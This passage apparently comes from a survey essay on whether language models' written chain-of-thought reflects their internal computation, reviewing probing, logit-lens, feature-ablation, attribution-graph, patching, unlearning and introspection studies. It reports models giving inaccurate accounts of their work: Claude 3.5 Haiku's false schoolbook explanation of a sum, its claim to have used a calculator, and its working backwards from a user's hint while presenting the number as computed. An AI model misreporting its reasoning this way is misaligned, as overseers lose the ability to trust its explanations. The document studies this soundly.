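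Even a perfect probe does not show that the model uses the information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proves this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. It has three internal units, which hold

i + j,  i + j + k,  and k,

and it multiplies them by 0, 1 and 0 to get its output. Given 3, 4 and 5, the units hold 7, 12 and 5, and the output is 12. A probe on the first unit always reads the sum of the first two numbers correctly. But that unit has a weight of 0, so the output would still be 12 if somebody set it to 100. Suppose the network came with the explanation "3 plus 4 is 7, and 7 plus 5 is 12". A researcher who found the 7 inside might take the explanation as confirmed, although the network reached 12 without using the 7.

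Large models can also carry information that no later computation uses, such as leftovers from earlier layers. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes how Elazar and colleagues removed a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. They trained a probe, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this with new probes. The model did not always do much worse at its task after losing a property that probes could read well. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) notes that the model may still recover some of a removed property, or that the deletion may damage other properties correlated with it.

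### Reading the answer before the text states it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose, using its activations up to a given point in its chain of thought. For comparison, they also made the model answer at that point and asked another model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

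On a broad set of questions that mainly require recall, the probes and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the text indicated an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. One recall question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted option B with over 90 percent confidence before DeepSeek-R1 began to reason, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

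A probe that predicts an answer may be picking up something other than a decision, just as someone who knows a friend's tastes can often predict her order before she opens the menu. The forced answers partly address this objection, since they show that the model could already produce the answer. But an early answer can still change. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe reached 90 percent confidence in an option that fits Python 2. After the model identified the question as being about Python 3, both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

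The probes also provide some evidence that the text varies with the model's internal state. In DeepSeek-R1's responses to the recall questions, backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations were less than half as frequent when the probe was highly confident throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045 otherwise). One would expect this difference if the model wrote "wait" partly because it was uncertain. The order of events is less clear. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction on the recall questions but not on the science questions, while in GPT-OSS they tended to come before the shifts. These patterns also changed with how much text Boppana and colleagues examined around each shift.

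### How often text and activations agree on the timing

The logit lens is a way to read activations without training a classifier. It takes the step that turns the final layer's activation into next-token probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer's activation. This shows roughly what the model would write next if it skipped the remaining layers.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method on nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven sets of reasoning questions. After each step of a chain of thought, they measured the probability of the correct answer's token and counted the model as committed to the answer if that probability was above 0.3. They counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it. On average, the two labels agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. Thresholds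 between 0.1 and 0.5 gave nearly the same result.

This figure is only a rough guide to when models settle on an answer. Because both labels concern the correct answer, a model that is wrong throughout can score perfect agreement. The text label also counts an answer that the model merely mentions as one option among several. The logit lens shows what the model is about to write, which may not be everything it has worked out. In one problem, Qwen2.5 14B derived that a product is at least 16, but the probability of "16" was 0.00 at that step and rose to 1.00 at the next, where the model wrote that the minimum value is therefore 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in such derivations the lens may capture the model's commitment to the answer's token instead of its knowledge of the solution.

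Agreement also varied in ways that are hard to attribute to reasoning. On one set of knowledge questions, it was 0.90 for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 0.19 with 14 billion and 0.90 with 32 billion. Differences in how the models phrase their answers might explain this better than differences in how they reach them.

### What the confabulated steps are

Li and colleagues sorted the disagreements with five detectors, and a single step can trigger more than one. Of the 168,302 detections, 58.0 percent were what they call confabulated steps, in which the two labels disagree and the probability of the answer changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. They interpret these steps as text that looks like deliberation but is written after the model has settled on its answer.

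"Confabulated" usually describes a fluent, false report, but the criterion doesn't test whether anything in the step is false. Li and colleagues say they use the word only as a label for the pattern in time. In one of their examples, the probability of the correct answer was already 0.97 after the first step. The model then correctly calculated the average speeds of five runners and named Evelyn as the fastest. Those calculations may have had no effect on the answer, but they could still be an accurate record of arithmetic the model did as it wrote.

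The criterion also doesn't require a high probability. It includes steps where the text has already stated the answer but the probability stays near zero, which is the opposite of an answer settled in advance. Such steps may be common, since about 85 percent of the confabulated steps came from responses in which the lens did not register the answer at least two steps before the text stated it. On the knowledge questions, the answer generally appeared in the text first. Li and colleagues examined 1,704 confabulated steps more closely and found that the probability averaged 0.85 and the committed answer never changed during them. This supports their interpretation, but the sample is less than 2 percent of the total.

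Two further experiments tested whether confabulated steps affect the answer. In one, a truncation test, Li and colleagues took 2,088 responses in which no other detector responded strongly. They cut each response at the confabulated step where the correct answer was most probable and had the model answer from there. Its accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. They infer that the text after the cut was unnecessary. However, they chose the step where the correct answer was already most probable, so some advantage over a random step was to be expected. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science, accuracy was no higher than after nearby cuts.

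The corruption test is better evidence because it leaves the rest of the text in place. In 1,733 responses, Li and colleagues replaced the words of a confabulated step with equally long text from another response. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they did the same to a neighboring or random step. But this average combines larger effects in opposite directions. Replacing the steps raised accuracy by 9.7 points on a task that involves tracking shuffled objects and lowered it by 8.8 points on a symbolic logic task, which means the model did not ignore the text in those steps on either task.

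Li and colleagues also checked whether the signal they read has any influence on the model. They took the direction **d** that corresponds to the answer's token and changed the activation **h** to

**h** − α(**h** · **d**)**d**.

With α = 1, this removes the answer's component exactly. They also tried values of 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. In one model, this changed up to 11 of 20 answers on a planning task from right to wrong or from wrong to right. But any value above 1 reverses the component instead of removing it, and α = 10 makes it nine times as large in the opposite direction. At that strength, one response collapsed into fragments of the answer word. The experiment shows that the direction matters for writing the answer, but that could be true even if the model settled on the answer only at the end.

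On the same planning task, models almost never answered correctly without a chain of thought but were right more than 94 percent of the time with one. In one response, the probability of the correct answer was above 0.8 from the first step, and more than 30 steps followed. If the model had the answer after one step, it is strange that models could hardly ever give it without a chain of thought. The lens may instead have been responding to how likely the word was in that context.

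### Comparing a direct answer with a reasoned one

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, by Qianli Wang and colleagues, compares the internal features behind two answers to the same question. This comparison comes closer to showing whether the text describes the process that formed the answer, which we can't learn just from knowing when the answer forms.

Researchers find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary. They train it to use only a small fraction of these directions for any one activation, hoping that each direction will correspond to a single concept. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, an activation has 2,304 numbers, and the dictionary has about 16,000 features, of which roughly a hundred are active at once.

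Wang and colleagues studied five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. Each model answered questions from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), LogiQA (logic exams), and OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy (school science), first directly and then after writing a chain of thought. In both runs, the researchers took the activation at the position where the model gives its answer. For each layer, they applied a single ready-made autoencoder to the activations from both runs, so that the features would be the same in each. Earlier work had used a different autoencoder for each run and patched features from one run into the other.

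They measured overlap in three ways. Suppose feature A has strength 4 and feature B has strength 3 in the direct run, while A has strength 4 and feature C has strength 3 in the reasoned run.

| Measure | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | How closely the two lists of strengths point in the same direction | 16 / (5 × 5) = 0.64 |
| Jaccard similarity | Features active in both runs, divided by features active in either | 1 / 3 = 0.33 |
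| Recall | For the features of the direct run, their total strength in the reasoned run divided by their total strength in the direct run | 4 / 7 = 0.57 |

The real values were often higher. For Llama on LogiQA, they were 0.91, 0.61 and 0.86.

These measures only establish a resemblance between two internal states. To find out whether the shared features matter for the answer, Wang and colleagues subtracted them from the activation in the direct run and let the model finish. Their causal measure is the drop in the probability of the model's answer:

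Δp = p(answer) − p(answer without the shared features).

They then split the questions in each dataset at the median, once by cosine similarity and once by Δp, so about half of all questions had a large Δp. Among questions with high similarity, 54 percent had a large Δp, which makes it only about 8 percent more likely than among all questions. A researcher who relied on overlap would therefore learn almost nothing about which answers depended strongly on the shared features.

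### What happened when the shared features were gone

The table gives the average drop in probability across layers.

| Model | LogiQA | OpenbookQA | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

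Wang and colleagues treat a larger drop in an answer's probability as a sign of greater faithfulness. But the drop also depends on the model's initial confidence, since an answer with a probability of 0.2 cannot lose more than 0.2. This may be why the largest drops occur on easy science questions. Lanham and colleagues edited the written reasoning and found that answers to such questions hardly depended on it. The two findings are compatible, because a model that can answer directly may well use the same features after a chain of thought it did not need. In a small comparison on one model and one dataset, Δp correlated at only about 0.1 with the results of text-editing tests.

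Several control experiments tested whether removing other features would do as much damage. The next table shows the drops for two models on ARC-Easy.

| Features removed from the direct run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Random features active in only one of the runs | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Random features active only in the direct run | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Features active only in the direct run, chosen to match the size of the change | 0.17 | 0.14 |
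| The strongest features of the direct run, as many as were shared | 0.37 | 0.94 |

Removing additional features of the direct run along with the shared ones did not increase the drop. Wang and colleagues also removed features active only in the reasoned run, but only to check that their code worked, since this should not affect the direct answer.

For Qwen3 8B, the controls support the claim that the shared features matter more than others. They are less convincing for Llama, where removing features that were active only in the direct run did about half as much damage as removing the shared ones. Llama had on average 13.5 shared features on this dataset but only 5.2 that were active in the direct run alone, so this control could not remove as many features as the main experiment. The unshared features may have mattered just as much per feature.

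When Wang and colleagues removed the shared features from the reasoned run, the answer's probability also fell, by similar amounts. When they kept only the shared features in the direct run, the model's answer was, on average, at least as probable as before. Keeping an equal number of random features instead restored less than half of that probability. The results changed little when the autoencoder had a larger dictionary or fewer active features. So the direct and reasoned answers seem to depend on many of the same features, at least in the Qwen models.

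### Where the shared features might come from

Wang and colleagues kept only questions for which the direct and the reasoned answer were the same, and they took activations at the point where the model gives that answer. In both runs, the model is about to write the same token, so its activations must contain features that make this token likely. The two runs could share these features, and blocking them could prevent both answers, even if the model reached the answers in different ways. Neither result would therefore show that the answers came from the same process.

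In the reasoned run, the model may not need to work out the answer at this point. One chain of thought in the paper, about Chinese folk art, already contains the sentence "So, the answer is B," and the model could copy the letter from there.

The filter is meant to keep cases where reasoning improved the answer from distorting the comparison. Wang and colleagues also consider whether the shared features merely encode the answer. They gave the model each of the letters A to D on its own and recorded which features became active. Then they repeated the ablation on the direct run's features but left the chosen letter's features in place. The drop in probability was 99.7 percent as large as before, and they conclude that the effect reflects reasoning.

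This check is inconclusive. A model that has just read the letter B may be in a different state from one that is about to write it, so the test may have identified the wrong features. The ablation also still removed most features, about 95 of 100 in Qwen3 8B, which might destroy the answer whatever the other five encode. Finding the features that predict the coming answer across many questions and removing only those would be more informative.

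Another check left in place the features that were shared on more than 90 percent of the questions in a dataset, which probably reflect the multiple-choice format. This preserved 87 percent of the effect on average, but only 30 percent for Llama on LogiQA and 49 percent for the larger Gemma model. The check does not rule out that the effect comes from features that encode a particular answer, since no single letter is the answer to 90 percent of the questions. The finding that the shared features alone can restore the answer does not rule this out either, because features that encode the answer would also restore it.

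Some of the shared features seem to concern more than the answer. For the question about Chinese folk art, an AI model described features in the early layers as responding to Chinese names and cultural terms, and some influential features matched the content of the chain of thought. But both runs start from the same question, so these features could come from the question without any contribution from the reasoning. Wang and colleagues also found influential shared features that the chain of thought never mentioned.

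Researchers could help separate these possibilities by replacing the model's chain of thought with someone else's argument for the same answer. If the shared features and the drop in probability stayed much the same, researchers could not use them to tell whether the original text came from the model's own process. Wang and colleagues do not report such an experiment. They describe what they measure as "causal cross-path feature reuse" and say they do not claim to resolve the question of faithfulness definitively.

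Their ablation is therefore evidence that certain features drive the answer in both runs, but it does not test whether those features also produce the written reasoning. All the activations come from the answer position, after the model has finished reasoning, and the main ablation uses a run with no reasoning, so removing the features could not change the reasoning text.

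## What do tracing and altering the internal computation show?

Researchers can investigate where a model's written reasoning came from by picking a word in it and tracing what led the model to write that word. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this for a few short calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They also tested some of these traces by altering the model's computation.

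### How an attribution graph works

Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a block of artificial neurons that processes the information at each position. The neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore build a replacement model by substituting a more interpretable component for the neurons.

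This component, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the neurons' output from an activation instead of reconstructing the activation. Each feature takes the activation at one layer as input and contributes to the predicted output of the neurons in that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

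The predictions have an average normalized error of 21.7 percent in Haiku. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

An attribution graph maps the influences within the corrected replacement, for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely output tokens. The arrow from a feature s to a feature t has the strength

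A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection. The input to t is the sum of the arrows that lead to it. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activity 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and a "capital" feature with activity 1 and weight 1 contributes 1. Three quarters of the input then comes from "Texas".

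Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and arrows that contribute most to the output. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behavior. The researchers then label the remaining features, mainly by looking at texts that activate them, and group features with similar roles by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step path.

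The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original. To test them, the researchers alter groups of features in the original, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if the state were not a real intermediate step. Changes in other features can be weaker evidence, because the technique holds part of the computation fixed and some of these changes match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

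### A sum explained by the schoolbook method

Haiku answered 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. When asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

In the graph for the answer, by contrast, some features estimate the size of the sum, at about 92. Others work out its last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The two paths run in parallel, and together they give 95.

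Interventions support this account. Using the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit was the one that 9 plus 9 would give. The pattern did not hold exactly when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, which gave 91 instead of 92. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

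The table of last digits was also active in text with no visible sum. In one academic citation, Haiku had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year was 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Haiku's explanation is therefore false about carrying and adding the tens. It is partly right about the ones, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. But anyone reciting the schoolbook method would mention those two digits, so this agreement is poor evidence that the explanation came from the computation. The researchers traced how the model produced the number 95, not how it produced the explanation, so the graph can help show whether the explanation is accurate but not where it came from. They suggest that the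 model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately. That is plausible, and it would mean that this explanation lacks the production link. It certainly lacks the use link, since Haiku gave the answer first.

### Three calculations with written steps

In three other cases, Haiku wrote its reasoning before the final answer, and Lindsey and colleagues traced numbers within that reasoning. These cases are therefore direct evidence about the production link.

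One problem required the square root of 0.64. According to the graph, Haiku computed the square root of 64 to get the number it wrote, much as its text implied.

Another prompt required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku cannot compute directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator and gave a value, but the graph contains no sign of a calculation.

The third problem involved multiplying the same cosine by 5, and the user added that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that leads to 4. In the graph, the digit 8 comes from the user's 4 and from the 5 that the model was about to multiply by, so the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to a step that would fit it.

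The evidence for these accounts differs in strength.

| Case | Evidence from the graph | Evidence from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 36 and 59 | Separate paths for rough size and last digit | Suppressing features for one path left the other mostly intact |
| Square root | The number comes from the root of 64 | Changing the user's suggested answer did not change the result |
| Cosine, no suggestion | No sign of a calculation | None |
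| Cosine, suggested answer | The number comes from dividing the suggestion by 5 | Suppressing the features involved moved the number away from 0.8; changing the suggestion changed where the reasoning ended |

The evidence is strongest for the backwards case. Suppressing any one of the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from writing 0.8, so these features helped produce that number. In Peirce's terms, the 0.8 is an index of the user's suggestion and only resembles a calculated cosine. A hint test would have recorded only whether the text mentioned the suggestion. Tracing also shows that the model obtained the number by division but presented it as the cosine, so the text is false as well as incomplete.

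Haiku had no calculator, so we know without the graph that its statement about using one is false. The graph is the only evidence that it simply guessed. Lindsey and colleagues say they cannot rule out a computation that their method misses. For instance, the model might favor certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

The square root case falls in between. Changing the suggested answer shows that Haiku did not take its result from the user, though its reasoning included some second-guessing. The evidence that it found the number by the operation it named comes from the graph.

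Tracing leaves two parts of the backwards case unexplained. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information from the user's "4" reached the written step, but not why the model attended to the "4". Tracing the 0.8 also doesn't show how the model reached its final answer. The model may have multiplied 0.8 by 5 or copied the 4 from the user's message, so the use link is unresolved.

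Haiku can work backwards in poetry as well as in dishonest-looking arithmetic. Before it begins the second line of a rhyming couplet, it sometimes activates features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", and then writes toward that word. Lindsey and colleagues activated features for a different last word in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time. A line that seems to lead naturally to its last word can therefore have been written to fit that word, and reasoning can likewise have been written to fit its conclusion.

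### What the graphs can miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from these successes. They also say that the reasoning examples are somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about each result beforehand. The cases show that a model's written reasoning can misdescribe the computation that produced it and that a written step can also match that computation, but they can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

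Graphs are also more reliable in what they include than in what they omit. Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement for a small 18-layer model without its prompt-specific corrections. Its most likely next token matched the original's in half of the test cases, which were limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they altered activations in both the original and the corrected replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged in later layers.

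A graph may also leave out intermediate steps that exist in the original model. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model whose wiring the researchers already knew. The transcoder could turn a circuit of several successive steps into a sum of direct effects and still match the model's behavior. The usual training penalty, which favors using few features, can encourage this. If a model's text describes three steps and the graph shows one, the other two may have been lost in the replacement. In the backwards cosine case, suppressing specific features changed a specific number, which is therefore much better evidence than the missing calculation in the calculator case.

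Other groups have taken up the method. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

### Moving features into a run without reasoning

Tracing takes a lot of manual work for each prompt. Activation patching is easier to apply to many prompts. Researchers copy part of the activation from one run of a model into another and check whether an effect carries over. Chen, Plaat and van Stein applied this method to features from sparse autoencoders in *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025; presented at AAAI 2026).

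They used two open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and up to 1,000 grade-school math problems per condition. In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt contained three worked examples followed by the problem. In the other condition, it contained only the problem. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each prompt, in the second layer, and rewrote it as a list of feature strengths. They then moved some of these strengths from the first run into the second and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

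Δ log P = log P(answer after the swap) − log P(answer before the swap).

In the larger model, moving just the two features that differed most between the runs raised the answer's log-probability by more than 2.5, which would make the answer about twelve times as probable if the logarithm is natural. With a larger dictionary of features, the gain was more than 3.2. Moving 128 features gave smaller gains of about 1.8 and 2.4. In the smaller model, moving features from the worked-example run did not raise the log-probability and often lowered it, by as much as 8.

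Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models. Their experiment does not test this, because it has no explanation whose production link or use link could be tested. At the point of the swap, the model has read three worked examples but has not yet written any reasoning of its own. The result shows that reading worked examples leaves something in the activations that makes the correct answer more likely. This could be information about how to solve the problem, or only a cue that a number should come next, which would also make many wrong numbers more likely. The result doesn't even show that the model holds the knowledge stated in any particular step.

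The experiment is also hard to interpret because, in the larger model, features chosen at random often worked better than the features that differed most. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But they trained a separate autoencoder for each condition, so the tenth feature in one may be unrelated to the tenth in the other. If the swaps matched features by position, they replaced each feature's value with a more or less unrelated one, and it would be no surprise that choosing the features carefully didn't help.

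### A mediation score for each layer

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, use patching on prompts that do contain reasoning. They run a model on a question followed by reasoning and an answer, and again on the question and answer alone. At one layer at a time, they replace the activations at the positions of the reasoning with activations from the second run, and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. Their CoT Mediation Index for a layer is

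CMI = (drop for the reasoning − drop for the control) / (sum of the two drops).

The index is set to zero if it would be negative or if both drops are tiny, and the denominator is adjusted when it is very small. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. "Bypass" is one minus the index.

On 20 yes-or-no questions that call for several facts, the average score over all layers was low for all eleven models, ranging from zero for Qwen3 4B to 0.123 for a Phi model that sends different tokens through different parts of its network. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, while phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but had no special training for reasoning, scored 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that the training explains the difference. It may, but the two models also differ in other ways. The published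 figures probably contain a copying error, since phi-2 and Qwen3 0.6B have identical entries in every column.

The index concerns only the use link, not the production link, because the models did not write the reasoning. For the yes-or-no questions, the reasoning consisted of facts, subquestions and evidence supplied with the dataset. In a second experiment, on 20 grade-school math problems, it was a ready-made solution. The index for DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, ranged from zero on five of those problems to 0.87 on one.

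A third experiment used ten questions about common misconceptions. The prompts contained no reasoning beyond the sentence "Let's think step by step." The index was almost always zero, which the paper calls a "near-total bypass regime". This result shows that the added sentence had little effect on the answers, but it doesn't show whether models bypass actual reasoning.

A low score is ambiguous even when the prompt contains real reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that attention may already have copied the relevant information from the reasoning to later positions, and patching the reasoning after the layer where this happens has no effect. On the yes-or-no questions, DialoGPT-large scored above zero only in the first three of its 36 layers, as one would expect if the information moved early. Its average of 0.014 would then reflect how early the information moved, not how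 much the answer depended on the reasoning.

The subtraction creates a second ambiguity. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 2.0 and patching random other positions, some of them in the question, lowers it by 2.5, the index is zero even though the reasoning mattered a great deal. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that the answer does not depend on the reasoning text, although a high score is good evidence that it does.

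### Unlearning a single step

Editing or patching a chain of thought leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model may recover the removed information from its weights. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) changes the weights instead, using the unlearning test that Zaman and Srivastava later used. If a model supports its answer with the statement that copper is denser than water, the researchers try to make it unlearn that statement. They then ask the question again, without a chain of thought, to check whether the answer changes.

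They first split the chain into sentences. For each sentence, they start from the original model and train it to give the sentence's content words a lower probability, while keeping its behavior on sentences from other questions close to what it was. The training adjusts only one set of weights in each block of neurons, where earlier research suggests that models store facts. A chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its sentences changes the answer. A finer measure gives each sentence a score,

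p(original answer before unlearning) − p(original answer after unlearning).

The experiments covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning lowered the probability of the targeted sentences by 19 to 72 percent, depending on the model and the questions. The models still gave the same answers to at least about 95 percent of a sample of other questions from the same set, and their accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

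Tutek and colleagues compared unlearning with the mistake test, in which researchers insert an error into the text. Each cell below gives the percentage of chains that changed the answer under unlearning, followed by the percentage under the mistake test.

| Model | Hard school science | Elementary science | Sports | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
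| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Unlearning usually changed the answer more often. The clearest exception was Phi-3 on the yes-or-no questions, where unlearning also worked least well, lowering the probability of the targeted sentences by only 19 percent.

Tutek and colleagues infer that tests which edit the text may underestimate faithfulness, but the two tests measure different things. The mistake test checks the use link. In the unlearning test, the text is absent when the model answers, so the test can only show that the model holds the stated knowledge and relies on it when answering directly. On an easy question, a model could rely heavily on what it knows about copper without using the sentence that states it. Because the model answers without the text,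 Tutek and colleagues restrict the test to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, which excludes every case in which writing the chain changed the answer.

Unlearning comes somewhat closer to showing the production link than the two patching studies do, because a single change to the weights makes a sentence less likely and also alters the answer. The sentence and the answer appear to depend on something in common, which could be a stored fact that the model uses in two separate computations, one to answer and one to write a suitable explanation. In that case, the sentence would be true and relevant to the answer, but the model might have written it even if it had not used the fact to reach this answer.

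A chain can also pass the test because of a sentence that is not part of its argument. In one of the paper's examples, unlearning a sentence that only stated the model's answer made that answer less likely. We would expect this whether or not the preceding argument had anything to do with the answer.

An unchanged answer does not prove that a chain is unfaithful, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may be able to reach the same answer another way. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds. They also found that answers changed more often where unlearning was more successful, with an average correlation of 0.94, and read this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning might also damage related knowledge that the unlearned sentence never mentioned, and their controls might not detect this because they use other questions.

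In this test, participants' ratings of how well individual steps supported the model's answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning those steps. The correlation rose to 0.27 when the researchers excluded steps whose unlearning had made the original answer more likely.

Finally, Tutek and colleagues had the models write new chains of thought after unlearning. They looked at cases where unlearning had changed the answer and the new answer was the same with and without a chain. An AI judge found that the new chain supported a different answer from the old one in 67 to 94 percent of these cases, which the researchers take as confirmation that the unlearned step had been part of the model's real reasoning. But they had selected cases where the answer had already changed, and a model that chooses an answer before writing an argument for it would also write a new argument for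 a new answer.

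## Can a model correctly report a state that researchers have put into it?

Researchers who trace or unlearn part of a computation first have to work out what the model was doing, and they may get it wrong. They avoid this problem if they plant a state in the model themselves. For example, they can add the activation pattern for "bread" while asking the model, without mentioning bread, whether it notices an unusual thought. Because they know what they added and when, they can see whether the report follows it, which makes this the most direct test of the production link.

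### When a report counts as introspection

Researchers who run such tests usually describe them as tests of introspection, but they disagree about what the word requires. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a modest definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. This definition is nearly the same as that of causal grounding.

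Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini cannot do that, and they think the description most likely imitates what human writers say about their work.

The second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program running the model picks each token. The model cannot read this setting, but it can read the text it writes, which the setting affects. At a low temperature, Gemini described its responses as consistent and accurate and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan accept such estimates as a minimal form of introspection. However, Gemini failed when they used the same prompt at a high temperature.

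Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a causal link between a state and a report is not enough for introspection. If an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she may report that she has a fever. Her fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They therefore also require privileged access, meaning that the report must be more reliable than anything a third party could obtain with the same or less computation.

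They asked four models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at various temperatures and then judge whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. These results count against the temperature example even by Comșa and Shanahan's definition, because the models' answers depended much more on the requested style than on the actual temperature.

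A report can be causally grounded even if the model has no privileged access to its own state, just as a thermometer reading indicates fever no matter who reads it. But an auditor who could infer the same state from the model's text would learn nothing new from the report.

### Four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets stricter conditions. The first two are accuracy and grounding, Lindsey's term for the production link. The third, internality, requires that the state not influence the description through text the model has already written, which rules out the temperature example.

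The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent its own state internally, not just put it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that make a model more likely to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. It may write "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to begin, and then "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is true and depends on the planted state, but nothing in the model represented the fact that it was thinking about love until it wrote the last word.

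Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Planting the concept "bread" does not in itself push the model toward answering "yes", so a model that answers yes must have processed the planted state further. He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

### How concept injection works

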